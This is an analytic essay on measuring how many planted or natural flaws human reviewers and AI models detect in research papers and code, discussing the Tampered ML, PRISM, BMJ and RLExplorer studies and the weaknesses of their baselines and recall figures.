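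Reviewers normally receive one version of an experiment, without a sound copy to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues imitated this by having models score each design alone from 0 to 100. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, Opus 5 gave the sound design the higher score 68.8% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. If it recognised the flaw in some pairs and guessed in the rest, it recognised

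**2 × 68.8% − 100% = 38%**

of the flaws. When it saw the two designs side by side, it chose correctly in more than 85% of individual presentations, which by the same reasoning means that it recognised over 70%. The calculation is crude, but it shows how much the comparison copy helps.

Even 38% is not comparable with the BMJ's detection rate. The designs were a few pages long at most, and the model only had to score the flawed design in each pair lower, not name the flaw. Ebadian and colleagues had also removed pairs that were easy for several models, so the models would have done better on an unfiltered set.

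Often a model identified the altered detail but treated it as acceptable because it was common practice or because the design disclosed it. Human reviewers make much the same mistake when they read how a trial allocated its patients and see nothing wrong.

### Why the human choices in Tampered ML are not a baseline

Ebadian and colleagues also recruited 92 people with graduate-level training in machine learning, who examined 210 pairs of designs, with one person assigned to each pair. Before learning which design contained the planted flaw, they chose the original in 123 cases (59%) and the altered version in 73, and marked 14 as unclear. Comparing the 59% with Opus 5's result is not enough to conclude that AI is much better than people at judging experiments.

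The researchers warn against treating the 59% as a human baseline, with good reason. The participants knew that one design in each pair had been altered, and they saw the differences highlighted, so their task was far easier than reviewing, which requires searching for the flaw. But the researchers had deliberately picked many pairs that the strongest models got wrong, which probably made the sample harder than the full set. The participants also had less reason to spend time on the choice, because it was only a preliminary step before their main job of checking the planted flaws. These influences work in different directions, and nobody knows how large they are, so the 59% can't be adjusted to correct for them.

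After making their choice, participants learned what the flaw was meant to be and judged whether it was real and serious enough to make the design clearly worse:

| First choice | Pairs | Flaw valid | Ambiguous | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 123 | 114 | 9 | 0 |
| Altered design | 73 | 46 | 14 | 13 |
| Unclear | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 210 | 166 | 27 | 17 |

They judged 44 of the 210 flaws (21%) to be ambiguous or invalid. Most often, they agreed that the method had changed but thought the new version was a reasonable alternative, or that its drawbacks depended on details that neither design gave. After adjusting for the large number of difficult pairs in the sample, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the flaws in the full set are valid (95% confidence interval: 81% to 91%).

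Participants who had chosen the altered design accepted the flaw as valid in 63% of cases, compared with 93% for those who had chosen the original. When the first group rejected the flaw, they may sometimes have been right to prefer the altered design. But they may also have been reluctant to admit that they had just chosen wrongly, and no second person judged the same pair.

Planted errors that are not really errors lower the measured detection rate, even though reviewers are right not to report them. If 14% of the planted errors are invalid, and reviewers report 30% of the real ones and none of the others, the measured rate is 26%. The BMJ team also had to judge which of its planted errors were serious, but the rules for clinical trials gave it a firmer basis for those judgments.

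### The 31% in PRISM

The human result in PRISM looks like a direct confirmation of the BMJ's. Phan and colleagues report that human reviewers identified 31.1% of the critical flaws in 600 papers submitted to three machine learning conferences, and BMJ reviewers found 31% of the major errors in the three test papers. But nobody planted errors in the 600 papers, so the researchers had to produce a list of flaws in another way:

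1. A language model extracted every criticism from the human and AI reviews of a paper and merged those that described the same problem.
2. A language model compared each criticism with the paper and discarded the ones it considered invalid.
3. It classed the rest as critical if fixing them would take new experiments, a revised proof or a change to a central claim, and as minor if rewriting was enough.

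The 31.1% recall is the average share of the critical flaws on this list that the human reviewers had raised. The list omits flaws that nobody noticed, as any count of natural errors does, so the true share could be much lower.

The list also depends on which AI systems take part. On one paper that Phan and colleagues discuss, three human reviewers together raised 11 valid flaws. Reviewer2, an AI system, also raised 11, and two of these were the same as the human reviewers'. All of these flaws happened to be minor, but the arithmetic is the same for critical ones:

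| Who contributes to the list | Flaws on the list | Human recall |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers only | 11 | 100% |
| Human reviewers and Reviewer2 | 20 | 55% |
| The same, plus an imagined AI system that adds ten new flaws | 30 | 37% |

The human reviews are the same in every row. PRISM's human recall would therefore fall if the researchers added an AI system that raised many valid new criticisms. In the BMJ experiments, the number of planted errors was fixed at nine, regardless of what any reviewer wrote.

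Measured recall also depends on which model acts as the judge. On a sample of 150 papers, Reviewer2's recall of critical flaws fell from 61% to 51% when another model replaced Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Experienced researchers who rechecked some of the verdicts agreed with Gemini 78% of the time about whether a flaw was valid, but less well about whether it was critical.

The human figure of 31.1% may not describe a single reviewer. Phan and colleagues combine all the human reviews of a paper in the examples they publish. If they did the same for the 31.1%, the comparable BMJ figure is the panel rate, which was between about 49% and 64% for three reviewers of paper 1. The match between the two 31% figures is best treated as a coincidence.

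### What unaided people have been tested on

No published experiment appears to have planted errors in machine learning papers and counted how many of the errors unaided people found. Researchers have used the existing collections of planted errors to test AI. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used language models to insert 10 to 20 errors into each of 220 conference papers, but only AI systems looked for them. *To Err Is Human* planted 90 errors in copies of five papers by its own authors and tested only its own AI checker, which found 60% of them.

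Some of these projects used people as judges. In an extension of *FLAWS* to other areas of computer science, two experts assessed the quality of each of 24 planted errors. Judging an error that someone has already pointed out is much easier than finding it, so this work gives no detection rate either.

*Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, concludes from Liu and Shah's test of GPT-4 that language models can perform comparably to human experts, although that test included no humans.

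The closest experiment with people used code. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) presents a tool for finding faults in programs that learn by trial and error. To test it, the researchers took five faults from questions programmers had posted online and planted them in a simple program that learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. The faults made the program learn badly without crashing it.

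Fifteen people who worked on such programs, with a median of two years' experience, had the code explained to them and then had 15 minutes to find the faults without the tool. They knew there were several faults and could search the web, and the researchers had marked where the faults were. They got credit for a fault only if they identified its cause.

The 15 participants found an average of 0.87 of the five faults, or 17%. Six found none, and nobody found all five. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 7% to 28%. In a further ten minutes with the tool, they found another 3.1 faults on average.

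The low rate is surprising because the markings removed the need to search. It suggests that access to code is not enough to find errors, since a person can look at a faulty line and not see what is wrong with it. But 15 minutes is far less time than BMJ reviewers spent on a paper. Two of the faults were also of low severity, and researchers who want to demonstrate a tool have a reason to choose faults that people struggle with. The 17% rate comes from one small program reviewed under time pressure, so it is weak evidence of how many errors a reviewer would find in a paper.

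In *UMLAUT*, Schoop, Huang and Hartmann (2021) gave 15 participants faulty machine learning programs, and the participants fixed significantly more bugs with a debugging tool than without it. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which AI models trained as critics caught more bugs in AI-written code than unaided people did, though the models also reported some bugs that didn't exist. Neither study asked people to judge whether an experiment supported its conclusion.

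A test for machine learning could use a paper like the one about chest scans, with some planted errors visible in the text and others only in the code. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to receive the paper alone, the paper and its code, or the paper and its code with enough paid time to run the code. They would report separate detection rates for the two sets of errors. Reviewers with only the paper could only guess at the errors in the code, so their detection rate for those errors would measure how often a general suspicion happens to be right.
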